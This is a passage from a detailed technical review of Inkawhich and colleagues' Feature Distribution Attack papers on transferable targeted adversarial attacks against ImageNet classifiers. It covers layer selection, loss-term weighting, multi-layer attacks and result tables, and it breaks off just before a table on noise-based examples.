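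The momentum method uses only the surrogate, while FDA also uses the surrogate's training images and their labels. The same NeurIPS reviewer called this comparison unfair, especially when the victim was trained on the same images. Inkawhich and colleagues replied that ready-made surrogates exist mainly for benchmarks such as ImageNet, and that for most other tasks an attacker would have to train a surrogate and would need similar data anyway.

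That is a good answer about what the attack requires in practice. It doesn't settle how much of the gain comes from using inner layers and how much comes from using extra labeled images, because none of the baselines could use those images during the attack. The reply describes the first FDA as a "proof-of-concept" that attacks with learned feature distributions work on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and the 1,000-class table supports that narrower claim.

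### Why a term with a weight of one millionth helps

The feature-distance term raised targeted success from 18.1% to 30.9%, although its size suggests that it should make no difference. Even if the features move by the full length of the clean feature map, the term adds only 0.000001 to a probability between 0 and 1.

Moving the features away from their starting point is an effective way to cause errors. Inkawhich and colleagues also tested untargeted attacks on VGG-19, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. One version lowered the source class's probability, another combined this with the feature-distance term, and a third used only the distance. The combined version was generally the best. Averaged over the two surrogates, it caused error rates of 37% and 79% at the two budgets, 9 and 27 points above the best baseline. Lowering the source probability alone often did worse than the momentum method.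 With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, distance alone did slightly better than the combined version, even though it uses no auxiliary classifier.

These results explain why distance might be useful, but not how a weight of 10⁻⁶ gives it any influence. A likely explanation, inferred here from the formulas, is that the gradient of the class term shrinks to a similar size during the attack. For binary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the pixels is:

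∇J = −(1 − p) · ∇z

As the probability approaches 1, the factor 1 − p approaches 0:

| Logit z | Probability p | Factor 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 14 | 0.9999992 | 0.0000008 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

At a logit of about 14, the factor falls to one millionth, which equals the weight of the feature-distance term. If the logit and the relative distance are about equally sensitive to the pixels, the two terms have equal influence at this point, and the distance term dominates at higher logits. If the logit is 100 times as sensitive, the balance point rises only to about 18.

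The momentum method rescales every gradient and follows only the sign of the running total, so each color value still changes by the full 1.6/255 per step even when all the gradients are around one millionth. Once the class term has faded, the feature-distance term can determine the direction of each new gradient, although the running total still includes earlier gradients.

The logit probably reaches 14. In a separate measurement, Inkawhich and colleagues ran FDA with steps of 0.00005, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and counted the steps needed to reach a probability of 99.9%. Depending on the network and layer, a wrong class took on average about 40 to 100 more steps than the image's own class. A hundred such steps change a color value by at most 0.005, which is less than one of the ten steps in the actual attack. A probability of 99.9% is a logit of 6.9, about halfway to 14, and most of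 the budget then remains. The comparison is only rough because tiny steps follow the gradient more closely than large ones.

Plain FDA keeps raising the logit even as p nears 1, because it has no second term and dividing by the gradient's size cancels the factor 1 − p. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, p rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. If the code calculates p before the loss, the new gradient is then zero, and only the running total from earlier steps still changes the image. The feature-distance term would keep supplying a gradient.

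The direction of that gradient may also matter. Suppose the class term has moved two features from (1, 1) to (4, 5), a displacement of (3, 4). The distance from the start grows fastest if the features continue in the same direction. So if the class term acts first, the distance term then extends the movement toward the target class instead of pushing the features in a random direction.

Earlier experiments suggest that such an extension helps transfer. The Intermediate Level Attack (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*) starts with a finished adversarial image and enlarges its displacement at one layer while roughly keeping the direction. In an ImageNet test of transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the victim's accuracy was 26.7% under this attack, compared with 50.2% under an output-loss attack that randomly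 resized its images. Both attacks were untargeted, so the results support the general idea but not the specific claim about target classes.

In the follow-up paper, Inkawhich and colleagues searched for the best weight separately for each surrogate and found 10⁻⁵ for ResNet-50 and 10⁻⁶ for DenseNet-121. These values fit the saturation account, under which a tenfold change in the weight moves the balance point by only 2.3 on the logit scale, so a range of small weights should work. A much larger weight would let distance dominate before the features had moved toward the target class, making the attack nearly untargeted.

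Similar reasoning may explain the high error rate of source minimization. If both of its probabilities enter the loss through binary cross-entropy, both gradients shrink as the attack succeeds, and the larger one sets the direction. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 differ by a factor of four, but that is a difference of only 1.4 on the logit scale. The attack would therefore push away from the source class almost as strongly as it pushes toward the target class.

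Cross-entropy at a network's output has a related problem. *S⁴ST* (2024) derives the loss's gradient for targeted attacks and shows that it vanishes as the surrogate becomes confident in the target class. Some later attacks instead maximize the raw target score, whose gradient doesn't vanish for this reason.

Maximizing the auxiliary classifier's logit instead of minimizing binary cross-entropy would also test whether saturation explains why the feature-distance term helps FDA. The class gradient would keep its full strength throughout, so a feature-distance term with a weight of 10⁻⁶ should have almost no effect. If the term still raised targeted success by 13 points, saturation could not be the reason.

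## Which single layer transfers best, and the explanation offered in 2020

In the ten-class test, Inkawhich and colleagues ran the Feature Distribution Attack from one layer at a time and plotted its success against the layer's depth. DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 each served as the surrogate, with the other two as victims. The best attacks came from layers inside the surrogate rather than from its class scores. They proposed that features up to the best transfer layer depend mainly on the training data and the task, while features after it become increasingly specific to the surrogate.

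### The sweep over depth

The sweep left out the earliest layers of every network. For ResNet-50, it covered each block from group 2 onward. For DenseNet-121, it sampled 13 of the 52 layers in blocks 2 to 4, with none between layers 2 and 14 of block 3. For VGG-19, it skipped the first eight convolutions because changes there had very little effect on the classification. The last point on each curve was for the logits, where the auxiliary classifier took the surrogate's 1,000 class scores as input.

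The table shows the peaks for the version with the feature-distance term, averaged over two victim networks. The third column gives the number of convolutional and fully connected layers up to the peak, counted the same way as the numbers in the networks' names.

| Surrogate | Best transfer layer | Position in the network | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | End of block 3 | 87 of 121 (72%) | 34% |
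| ResNet-50 | Group 3, block 5 | 37 of 50 (74%) | 18% |
| VGG-19 | 512-filter convolution 6 | 14 of 19 (74%) | 2.3% |

All three peaks are nearly three-quarters of the way through the network, on 14×14 grids. This pattern may not be a reliable rule of thumb, because it is based on only three networks and later searches found peaks at other depths. The VGG-19 peak is also uncertain. With at most 4,500 attacks per pair of networks, a rate of 2.3% is about 100 images, so a few dozen could change which layer comes first.

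Attacks from early layers caused many errors but few targeted successes. The best transfer layers of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 did well on both measures, and Inkawhich and colleagues found that they were also among the better layers for untargeted attacks on VGG-19. How well these layers represent the target class therefore can't fully explain why attacks from them transfer well.

### Finding the layer without the victim

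The curve differed between surrogates, but for a given surrogate it had much the same shape for both victims, as it had with the Activation Attack in 2019. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, for example, attacks transferred best from the end of block 3 whether the victim was ResNet-50 or VGG-19.

So an attacker can again use a stand-in victim to find the best layer. In the follow-up paper, Inkawhich and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, a pair they call a "sandbox". Each network served as the stand-in victim in the search for the other's best layer, using 200 held-out images. They then used the same layers to attack networks outside the search. The single-layer attack from ResNet-50 reached the target class on 13.6% of images against VGG-16 and 17.1% against ResNet-152, at least five times as often as the momentum method.

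These results show that a layer found in the sandbox works on other victims, but not that it is the best layer for them, because Inkawhich and colleagues did not repeat the search for each victim. The earlier 1,000-class test has the same limit, since it covered only the layers that had performed best in the ten-class sweep.

### The proposed turning point

According to Inkawhich and colleagues, a network's early layers may mainly build features that suit the data and the classes. Once those features are good enough, the remaining layers may adapt them to that network's way of producing class scores. Two networks trained for the same task would then have similar features up to some depth and different features after it.

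This would explain why success rises and then falls with depth. In layers before the turning point, the surrogate does not yet represent a goose clearly, so goose-like features may not lead to the label "goose". Later layers do, but attacking them also exploits details of the surrogate that the victim lacks. Inkawhich and colleagues propose that the peak of the targeted success curve "directly encodes the inflection point" between the two kinds of features.

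The idea extends earlier research on transfer learning, which had found that features become more specific to the task in deeper layers. Inkawhich and colleagues added a later stage in which features become specific to the model. They looked for signs of this stage in four measurements.

### Target-class shift

The first measurement is the target-class shift, which the paper calls "disruption". It is the rise in the target-class probability at layer L:

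shift = p(target | f_L(x′)) − p(target | f_L(x))

As before, x is the clean image and x′ the attacked one. If the goose classifier at some layer gives a bulldog photograph a probability of 0.01 before the attack and 0.71 after it, the shift is 0.70. Inkawhich and colleagues calculated the average shift at each layer of both networks, using auxiliary classifiers trained separately on the victim's feature maps. A real attacker couldn't do this for the victim, but it lets a researcher trace the attack through a network that wasn't used to create it.

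The result depended on where the attack came from:

- Attacks from the earliest layers caused a large shift in early layers and a smaller one in deeper layers.
- Attacks from the last layers, including the momentum method, caused the largest shift in the surrogate's last layers but not necessarily in the victim's.
- Attacks from the best transfer layers caused a large shift through much of both networks.

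The first result shows that an image can resemble the target class at one layer without receiving that label. Changes in early layers grow as they pass through the network, which is why they cause so many errors, but not in the direction of the target class.

Resembling the target class deeper in the network isn't always enough either. With DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the largest average shift at any layer of a victim was about 0.8, but no attack in the sweep reached the target class on much more than a third of the images. Many images therefore looked like the target class at some layer of the victim and still received another label.

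With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the largest shift in a victim was only about 0.4. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest this as a reason for VGG-19's poor results. The explanation is incomplete, since it leaves open why changes made on VGG-19 have so little effect on other networks' features. But the small shift makes it unlikely that these images come close to the target class throughout the victim and fail only at the end.

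The shift in the victim is the best of the four kinds of evidence, because the attack never used the victim's classifiers. A high shift at the surrogate's attacked layer is weak evidence, since the attack directly raised that probability. In the victim's last layers, the shift is nearly another measure of targeted success. The victim's middle layers are more informative. There, the momentum method caused little shift and the feature-based attacks caused a lot.

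In the follow-up paper, Inkawhich and colleagues repeated the measurement with 5,000 images per attack, transferring between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 in both directions. The single-layer attack again caused a large shift in the middle of both networks, but the shift was clearly larger in the surrogate than in the victim, even at layers the attack had not used. So the two networks only partly share their middle-layer features. The shift also fell sharply in the last few layers of both networks, most visibly in ResNet-50.

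### Agreement with the surrogate's output

The second measurement compares a layer's auxiliary classifiers with the surrogate's own class scores. For each of 500 images from the ten classes, Inkawhich and colleagues took the ten auxiliary logits at layer L and turned them into probabilities q with the softmax function. They did the same with the surrogate's logits for those ten classes, which gave probabilities r. The difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

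D = Σ q(c) · log [q(c) / r(c)]

The sum runs over the ten classes c. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In an example with three classes, auxiliary probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and output probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a divergence of about 0.17.

The paper plots the inverse of the average divergence and calls it "correlation", although it is not a correlation coefficient. This value was low in early layers and high in late ones, and in all three networks it began to rise sharply near the layer that transferred best. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the classifiers after this point "begin to overfit the architecture", while the features at the best layer still depend mostly on the task.

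The sharp rise may come from the way they plotted the data. The vertical scale runs to 250, which suggests that "inverse" means one divided by the divergence. Suppose the divergence halves at every layer, with no turning point anywhere:

| Layer | Divergence | One divided by the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 7 | 0.005 | 200 |

These numbers are invented, but a graph of the last column would look nearly flat at first and then appear to rise sharply, even though the divergence falls at the same rate throughout. Plotting the divergence on a logarithmic scale would show whether the real curves have a bend.

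Even a real bend would have other explanations. The images were clean photographs, most of which the surrogate classifies correctly, so a more accurate auxiliary classifier will agree with it more often because both are right. Agreement is also bound to rise near the output, since the last feature maps largely determine the class scores. Neither effect requires features that other networks lack. One could test for such features by also comparing each layer's classifiers with the victim's output. If the hypothesis is right, agreement with the surrogate should keep rising after the best layer while agreement with the victim stalls or falls.

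The measurement does show that the best layer's classifiers don't just copy the surrogate's output, so attacking that layer is different from attacking the output. Inkawhich and colleagues first took the low agreement between the two as a good sign, because it suggests that the features are not too specific to the surrogate. In the follow-up, they treated it as a possible weakness, because even the surrogate often doesn't assign images made this way to the target class. Both can be true, but then low agreement alone can't explain why a layer transfers well.

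### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. Inkawhich and colleagues made theirs with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients. They applied it to the auxiliary classifier for each photograph's own class at several depths of DenseNet-121, with further examples from ResNet-50.

In the early layers of DenseNet-121, large areas all over the image mattered. From layer 20 of block 3 to the end of that block, the maps narrowed to specific regions, which also mattered to the classifier on the logits. Inkawhich and colleagues infer from these maps and the agreement curves that the best layers use the same parts of the image as the final classification without following its scores too closely.

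For the photographs shown, this makes it unlikely that the classifiers at the best layer rely on entirely different parts of the picture, such as the background. But the paper presents the maps as examples from "several interesting inputs" and doesn't measure how concentrated they are across many images. The last broad map that the paper describes is from layer 2 of block 3 and the first narrow one is from layer 20, so the maps narrowed somewhere between those layers, at least four layers before the peak in the sweep.

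### Class separability

The last measurement counts how far an image has to move before a layer's auxiliary classifier is confident that it belongs to a class. For this, Inkawhich and colleagues used their runs with tiny steps, each of which ended when the classifier's probability passed 99.9%:

separability = average steps to a wrong class − average steps to the image's own class

If a bulldog photograph needs 15 steps to become a confident bulldog and 85 to become a confident goose, the separability is 70 steps.

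Attacks from early layers fail because the classifier's probability at those layers isn't linked to the final label. The layers do contain information about the classes, since even those nearest the input separated them to some extent. Tiny changes to the pixels were also enough to raise the probability past 99.9%.

DenseNet-121 generally separated the classes best, and VGG-19 was far behind the other two networks. Their targeted success rates follow the same order. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that better separation leaves less ambiguity about which class the attack is moving toward. With only three networks, however, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

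The measurement depends on the attack and the classifier as well as the features. If training gave one classifier logits twice as large as another's for the same feature maps, it would reach the logit of 6.9 needed for a probability of 99.9% where the other gives only 3.45. The image would need fewer steps, and the layer would probably seem less separable, although its features were the same. Part of the difference between layers may therefore come from how confident their classifiers are.

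In 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues had found no layer of the ImageNet DenseNet-121 that separated the classes well, but they measured separation by the angles between feature maps instead of with a classifier. Both findings can be true, because the angle between whole feature maps is affected by everything in the picture, including the background, while a trained classifier can pick out the few differences that matter. How well a layer separates the classes therefore depends on how separation is measured.

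### Does the peak mark a turning point?

The hypothesis is partly circular because it defines the turning point as the layer where targeted success peaks, then uses the turning point to explain the peak. Avoiding this requires finding the turning point without using attack success. The agreement curves and saliency maps were attempts to find it this way, but Inkawhich and colleagues examined them after the sweep, when they already knew which layers transferred best. A stronger test would be to take a network whose layers nobody has swept, predict its best layer from these measurements alone, and then attack from every layer to check the prediction.

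The layer that transfers best seems to depend partly on the attack. In the ImageNet DenseNet-121, the Activation Attack's best layer was a whole block earlier than the distribution-matching attack's, although the evidence for that layer is weak. If the peak reflected only a property of the surrogate's features, it should be at the same layer for both attacks.

The evidence is also correlational, since many things change together with depth: grids become coarser, channels become more numerous, auxiliary classifiers become more accurate, and the gradient passes through more of the surrogate to reach the pixels. The longer gradient path alone could cause the decline after the peak. When an attack starts from a deep layer, nearly all of the surrogate's weights affect its gradient, so the pixel changes may fit the surrogate too closely even if the deep features are similar in both networks.

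A direct test of the hypothesis would compare the features of separately trained networks at each depth. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had done this for an older, smaller design in *Convergent Learning* (2015). Inkawhich and colleagues say they may be extending that paper's theory. Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, each with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, but with different random starting weights. They then recorded how strongly each channel responded across the validation images and paired each channel in one network with the channel in another whose responses were most correlated with its own.

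Some channels matched almost perfectly, with correlations close to 1, while the worst matches were around 0.3. On average, channels matched best in the first convolutional layer, worst in the fourth, and better again in the fifth. If features simply became more specific to the network with depth, the fifth layer should have matched worse than the fourth.

This doesn't refute the 2020 hypothesis. The comparison covers only convolutional layers, so features could still diverge in the fully connected layers after them. Li and colleagues also found that two networks can represent the same information with different sets of channels, which a comparison of single channels would miss. Their networks differed only in their starting weights, while the 2020 surrogates and victims had different architectures. Still, the closest available evidence shows similarity falling and then recovering, not a single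 shift from shared to specific features.

### When the peak moved

Later searches by Inkawhich and colleagues give some idea of how stable the best layer is. In the follow-up paper, they replaced the fully connected auxiliary classifiers with smaller convolutional ones and searched again. They also trained a ResNet-50 on 15 broad classes, such as fish, bird and spider, each combining three to five ImageNet classes.

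| Surrogate and training data | Auxiliary classifiers | Best transfer layer | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Fully connected | End of block 3 | 72% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Convolutional | Block 3, layer 18 | 62% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Fully connected | Group 3, block 5 | 74% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Convolutional | Group 3, block 5 | 74% |
| ResNet-50, 15 broad classes | Convolutional | Group 4, block 1 | 86% |

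For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the peak stayed in the same block, which is good evidence that it isn't an accident of one classifier design. For DenseNet-121, the peak moved six layers earlier, to layer 18. The first sweep had not included that layer, so it might have transferred best in 2020 as well. But the new search did include the end of block 3, and layer 18 transferred better.

The difference may be noise. With 200 images, one target class each and a success rate of 20%, the standard error is almost 3 percentage points, which is enough to reorder neighboring layers. In the full tests against ResNet-50, the new attack from layer 18 reached the target class on only 20.4% of images, compared with 30.9% for the old attack from the end of block 3. The step size and the test images also differed, so the gap doesn't show which layer is better, only that other choices can matter as much as moving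 a few layers.

In the 15-class network, the peak came two blocks later, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because an easier task might be expected to need fewer layers and reach the turning point earlier. The later peak could be explained if a broad class like "fish" is more abstract than "goldfish" and takes more layers to form, or if a network with few classes needs less specialized processing at the end. Since the hypothesis can accommodate a shift in either direction, the result hardly tests it. The search for this network also included the output loss, so the selected layer worked best in combination with that loss and may not be the best on its own.

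The auxiliary classifiers themselves could produce part of the curve. Their hidden layers were the same size everywhere in the 2020 sweep, but the number of inputs varied widely with depth:

| Layer of ResNet-50 | Inputs to the classifier | Weights in the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | 401,408 | 80 million |
| Group 3 | 200,704 | 40 million |
| Group 4 | 100,352 | 20 million |
| Logits | 1,000 | 0.24 million |

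The classifiers for the earliest layers had the most weights to fit but no more photographs to learn from. They also had the hardest task, because they had to recognize a goose from simple features with only two hidden layers. An early layer could therefore give a poor result because it doesn't clearly represent a goose, as the hypothesis holds, or because its classifier failed to extract that representation.

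Inkawhich and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that a classifier designed for each layer might model the features better, but they used one design throughout for simplicity. Training larger and smaller classifiers at every layer and checking their accuracy on held-out photographs would help distinguish the two explanations. If better classifiers raised the success of early layers and moved the peak toward them, the curve would partly reflect how hard the features are to model.

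## Attacking several layers and the output together

A surrogate's middle layers may represent a bulldog photograph as a goose while its output still gives the photograph another label. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (NeurIPS 2020), Inkawhich and colleagues extended the Feature Distribution Attack by adding the surrogate's output loss and attacking up to five inner layers at once. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two changes together raised the targeted success rate from 19.4% to 57.9%.

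### The combined objective

The extension builds on the version of FDA with the feature-distance term. Its score at layer L is:

S_L = p_L(x′) + η · ‖f_L(x′) − f_L(x)‖₂ / ‖f_L(x)‖₂

Here p_L(x′) is the target-class probability from the auxiliary classifier at layer L, and η is the small weight on the feature-distance term. The output loss H is the surrogate's own cross-entropy for the target class.

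| Version | Name in the paper | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| One layer and the output | FDA+xent | S_L − γ · H |
| N layers | FDA(N) | λ₁S₁ + … + λ_N S_N |
| N layers and the output | FDA(N)+xent | λ₁S₁ + … + λ_N S_N − γ · H |

The layer weights λ are positive and add up to 1. All the experiments use equal weights, so with five layers each λ is 0.2. The attack takes ten momentum steps of 2/255, which could move a color value by 20/255, so it clips the total change to the usual budget of 16/255.

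A line search set γ to 10⁻⁴ for both surrogates. If the surrogate gives the target class a probability of one in a million, H is 13.8 and the penalty γH is only about 0.0014, while p_L can range from 0 to 1. Saturation may explain how such a small weight matters, as with the feature-distance term. If the inner-layer terms again enter the loss as binary cross-entropy, their gradients are scaled by 1 − p, which falls to 10⁻⁴ at a logit of about 9. The output loss would then start to dominate once the middle-layer features resembled the target class.

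The output gradient also shrinks as the surrogate becomes more confident in the target class. At a target probability of 0.9, it is about 10⁻⁵, which is the weight of the feature-distance term for ResNet-50. So the attack may optimize the middle layer first, then the output, then the feature distance. This order assumes that the three terms are about equally sensitive to changes in the pixels, and Inkawhich and colleagues did not report the gradients.

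### A smaller auxiliary classifier

Attacking five layers requires five auxiliary classifiers for each target class, and the fully connected design from the first FDA paper was too large for that. The new design has two convolutional blocks. Each block applies 128 filters of size 3×3, then a ReLU, then max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2×2 patch and so halves the grid's height and width. A single linear unit then produces the logit.

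In ResNet-50, group 3, block 5 has 1,024 channels on a 14×14 grid. Pooling reduces the grid to 7×7 and then to 3×3, with the leftover row and column dropped in the second step.

| Part of the classifier | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 × 3 × 1,024 × 128 | 1,179,648 |
| Second convolution | 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 | 147,456 |
| Linear unit | 3 × 3 × 128 × 1 | 1,152 |
| Total | | 1,328,256 |

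The fully connected classifier for the same layer had about 40 million weights, 30 times as many. This one has fewer because it uses the same filter weights at every position in the grid. This should also reduce the position problem, because a filter that responds to floppy ears does so wherever the ears are. Only the linear unit treats the nine remaining positions differently.

Each classifier trains on 8,000 batches of 64 feature maps, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples on average. The positive examples, about 256,000 in total, come from some 1,300 photographs, so each photograph is used almost 200 times. The negative examples cover at most a fifth of the other photographs in ImageNet. Training limits overfitting with the standard methods of dropout, which randomly switches off 30% of the linear unit's inputs, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

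*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) counts this extra training as a drawback of the FDA methods. The drawback grows with the number of target classes. For one class, the five classifiers process 2.56 million feature maps, equivalent to two passes through ImageNet. For all 1,000 classes, they process 2.56 billion. The training run in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* used at most 600,000 batches of 256 images, or about 154 million images. This comparison overstates FDA's computation, since the surrogate's weights stay fixed and many classifiers can share one set of feature maps. Once the classifiers are trained, attacking five layers takes only slightly more computation than attacking one.

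### Choosing the layers

ResNet-50 had 14 candidate layers and DenseNet-121 had 16. Testing every set of five would have meant 2,002 combinations for ResNet-50 and 4,368 for DenseNet-121, so Inkawhich and colleagues used a greedy search, which adds one layer at a time and never removes one:

1. Attack 200 held-out ImageNet images from each candidate layer and keep the layer with the highest targeted success rate.
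2. Attack from that layer together with each remaining candidate, and keep the best pair.
3. Continue in the same way up to five layers, where the improvement levels off.

This takes 60 trials for ResNet-50 and 70 for DenseNet-121, with each network again standing in as the other's victim.

| Order of selection | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group 3, block 5 | Block 3, layer 18 |
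| 2 | Group 2, block 4 | Block 2, layer 12 |
| 3 | Group 3, block 2 | Block 3, layer 10 |
| 4 | Group 3, block 6 | Block 4, layer 8 |
| 5 | Group 2, block 3 | Block 2, layer 10 |

Both searches added layers in the same pattern. Each started about two-thirds or three-quarters of the way through the network, went back to the last layer with a 28×28 grid, and then added a layer between those two. The fourth layer added was deeper than the starting one, and the fifth was the earliest of the set. Neither search added a neighbor of the starting layer second, probably because neighboring layers carry much the same information.

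A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the search was necessary or an attacker could just use the feature maps before each pooling layer. Inkawhich and colleagues replied that the shared pattern might serve as a rule of thumb and that they had no reason to expect a rougher choice of layers to ruin the attack, but they did not test one.

The search used only 200 images, so chance may have decided some of the layer choices, as in the search for the best single layer. In the full test from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, adding layer 10 of block 3 changed targeted success from 22.3% to 22.2%, though that layer presumably looked more useful on the 200 search images.

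### Results on ImageNet

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the new attacks and the momentum baseline in the same way, with 15,000 images and five target classes per image for each pair of networks. The first row shows the baseline, which uses only the output loss.

| Inner layers attacked | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, no output loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with output loss | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, no output loss | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, with output loss |
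|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0% | – | 2.3% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 28.4% | 51.7% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 55.2% | 22.2% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 38.1% | 57.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% | 50.1% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, attacks using only the output loss reached the target class 3.0% of the time, and attacks using only one middle layer reached it 19.4% of the time. Combining the two raised the rate to 40.3%, nearly twice the sum of the separate rates. Combining the output loss with more layers also helped. Five layers with the output loss did best against seven of the eight victims, while four layers did slightly better against ResNet-152.

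The single-layer baseline is weaker than the one in the first FDA paper, which makes the improvement look larger. With the old fully connected classifiers, one layer reached 24.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 30.9% in the other direction. The full attack is 2.4 and 1.6 times as successful as that, compared with 3.0 and 2.5 times as successful as the baseline in the table. This comparison is inexact because the two tests differ. Nobody combined the larger classifiers with several layers and output loss, so it remains unclear whether the smaller design reduced the attack's success.

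The layer search did not use the other victims. The next table gives the targeted success rates against them and adds a stronger output-loss baseline, the skip gradient method. This method gives less weight to the gradient that passes through a network's blocks, relative to the gradient that bypasses them.

| Surrogate | Victim | Momentum method | With skip gradients | One layer | Five layers and output loss |
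|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 13.6% | 43.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 17.1% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 22.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 20.6% | 48.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | 5.5% | 10.0% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 10.7% | 24.4% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the additions multiplied targeted success on these victims by 3.0 to 3.2, about the same as when DenseNet-121 was the victim. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, they multiplied it by 2.2 to 2.3, only slightly less than when ResNet-50 was the victim. The selected layers therefore don't seem to depend much on the victim used in the search.

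A shared architecture helped less consistently. Attacks built on DenseNet-121 transferred best by far to DenseNet-201, but attacks built on ResNet-50 transferred better to DenseNet-121 than to ResNet-152. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, was the hardest to make predict a chosen class, although the full attack made it misclassify 86% to 89% of the images.

Adding output loss lowered the error rate in every pair, regardless of the number of layers. For the one-layer attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the error rate fell from 90.3% to 84.4%, while targeted success doubled and the share of errors in the target class rose from 21% to 48%. One possible reason is that output loss keeps moving images toward the target class when the feature-distance term would otherwise set the direction. Fewer images would then end up in arbitrary wrong classes, and some that miss the target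 would keep their original label.

### A late layer can do part of the output loss's work

With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, attacking a second and third layer hardly raised targeted success on ResNet-50, but adding a fourth nearly doubled it, from 22.2% to 43.7%. The first three layers attacked were in blocks 2 and 3, and the fourth was layer 8 of block 4, the network's last block. Adding it also raised success from 26.0% to 42.6% on VGG-16 and from 37.1% to 67.5% on DenseNet-201.

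The gain from adding the late layer was much smaller when the attack already used output loss, from 41.7% to 49.4%. Output loss added 19.5 points to the three-layer attack but only 5.7 points to the four-layer one. The late layer also lowered the error rate, from 95.1% to 92.9% on ResNet-50, as output loss does. Both additions probably correct the same weakness, in which the middle layers resemble the target class but the resemblance does not last to the end of the network.

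For ResNet-50, the search never chose a layer from group 4. The fourth layer it chose was in group 3, immediately after the starting layer. Adding this layer without output loss gained only 7.1 points, and adding output loss afterward still gained 19.2 points. If the explanation is right, replacing the fourth layer with one from group 4 should reduce the benefit of output loss.

These gains only partly fit the idea that features become too specific to the surrogate after the best transfer layer. Attacking the output alone transfers very poorly, but adding the output to a middle-layer attack produces one of the largest improvements in the table. The output must therefore contain some information that other networks share, at least when they have the same classes and training images. Perhaps an attack on the late layers can reach the target label in many ways, most of which work only on the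 surrogate, and the middle-layer term favors those that also work on other networks.

The experiments cannot separate the effect of using different depths from the effect of using more classifiers. Each auxiliary classifier has its own quirks, and an image that has to fool five of them can rely less on the quirks of any one. An attack using five separately trained classifiers at the same layer would test this. If it did nearly as well as the five-layer attack, using different depths would matter less than the results suggest.

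### Tracing the changes through both networks

Inkawhich and colleagues used their measurements of target-class shift in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 to see where each addition took effect.

| Change to the attack | Where the shift increased |
|---|---|
| Adding a second, earlier layer | Early layers of both networks |
| Going from two layers to four | Later layers of both networks |
| Adding output loss | Last few layers of both networks |

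The increases in the victim are again the better evidence. They indicate that early and late layers of the surrogate each have some counterpart at roughly the same depth in the victim.

The effect of output loss is clearest in attacks from DenseNet-121 on ResNet-50. Adding output loss to the single-layer attack leaves the shift in ResNet-50's early and middle layers about the same and increases it only in the last three. So output loss doesn't seem to improve targeted success by making the middle-layer features more goose-like. However, the larger shift in the last three layers is partly another measure of that same improvement.

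### More layers or more surrogates

Using more surrogates was already the usual way to improve targeted transfer. To compare this with adding layers, Inkawhich and colleagues ran the momentum method on groups of one to five networks, averaging their output losses with equal weights. The first group contained only their usual surrogate, and each larger group added one network, in the order DenseNet-161, ResNet-101, VGG-19 and ResNet-34.

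FDA with output loss used only one surrogate, but it had higher error rates and targeted success than the groups of surrogates in every pair tested. The groups improved most when they included a model from the victim's architecture family. Against VGG-16, targeted success rose sharply when VGG-19 was added to DenseNet-121's group. Against ResNet-50, it rose most with ResNet-101 and ResNet-34 in the group. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't be sure of having a model from the same family.

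The short run and the lack of training images disadvantaged the groups, as they did the single-surrogate baseline, so the comparison doesn't show that attacking inner layers always helps more than adding networks. The methods can also be combined by attacking several layers in each of several surrogates, which Inkawhich and colleagues left for future work.

### Images built from random noise

A photograph of a bulldog contains evidence for "bulldog" that the attack has to overcome. To remove this complication, Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise and changed it over 200 steps so that the surrogate would classify it as the target class. They call the results distal adversarial examples. They set no limit on how much the pixels could change, and they averaged each reported figure over 4,000 images with random target classes. The baseline was projected gradient descent on the output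 loss, without momentum, because momentum made these images transfer worse.

The table shows how often the target class was the victim model's top prediction, followed by how often it was in the top five. The surrogate is ResNet-50.

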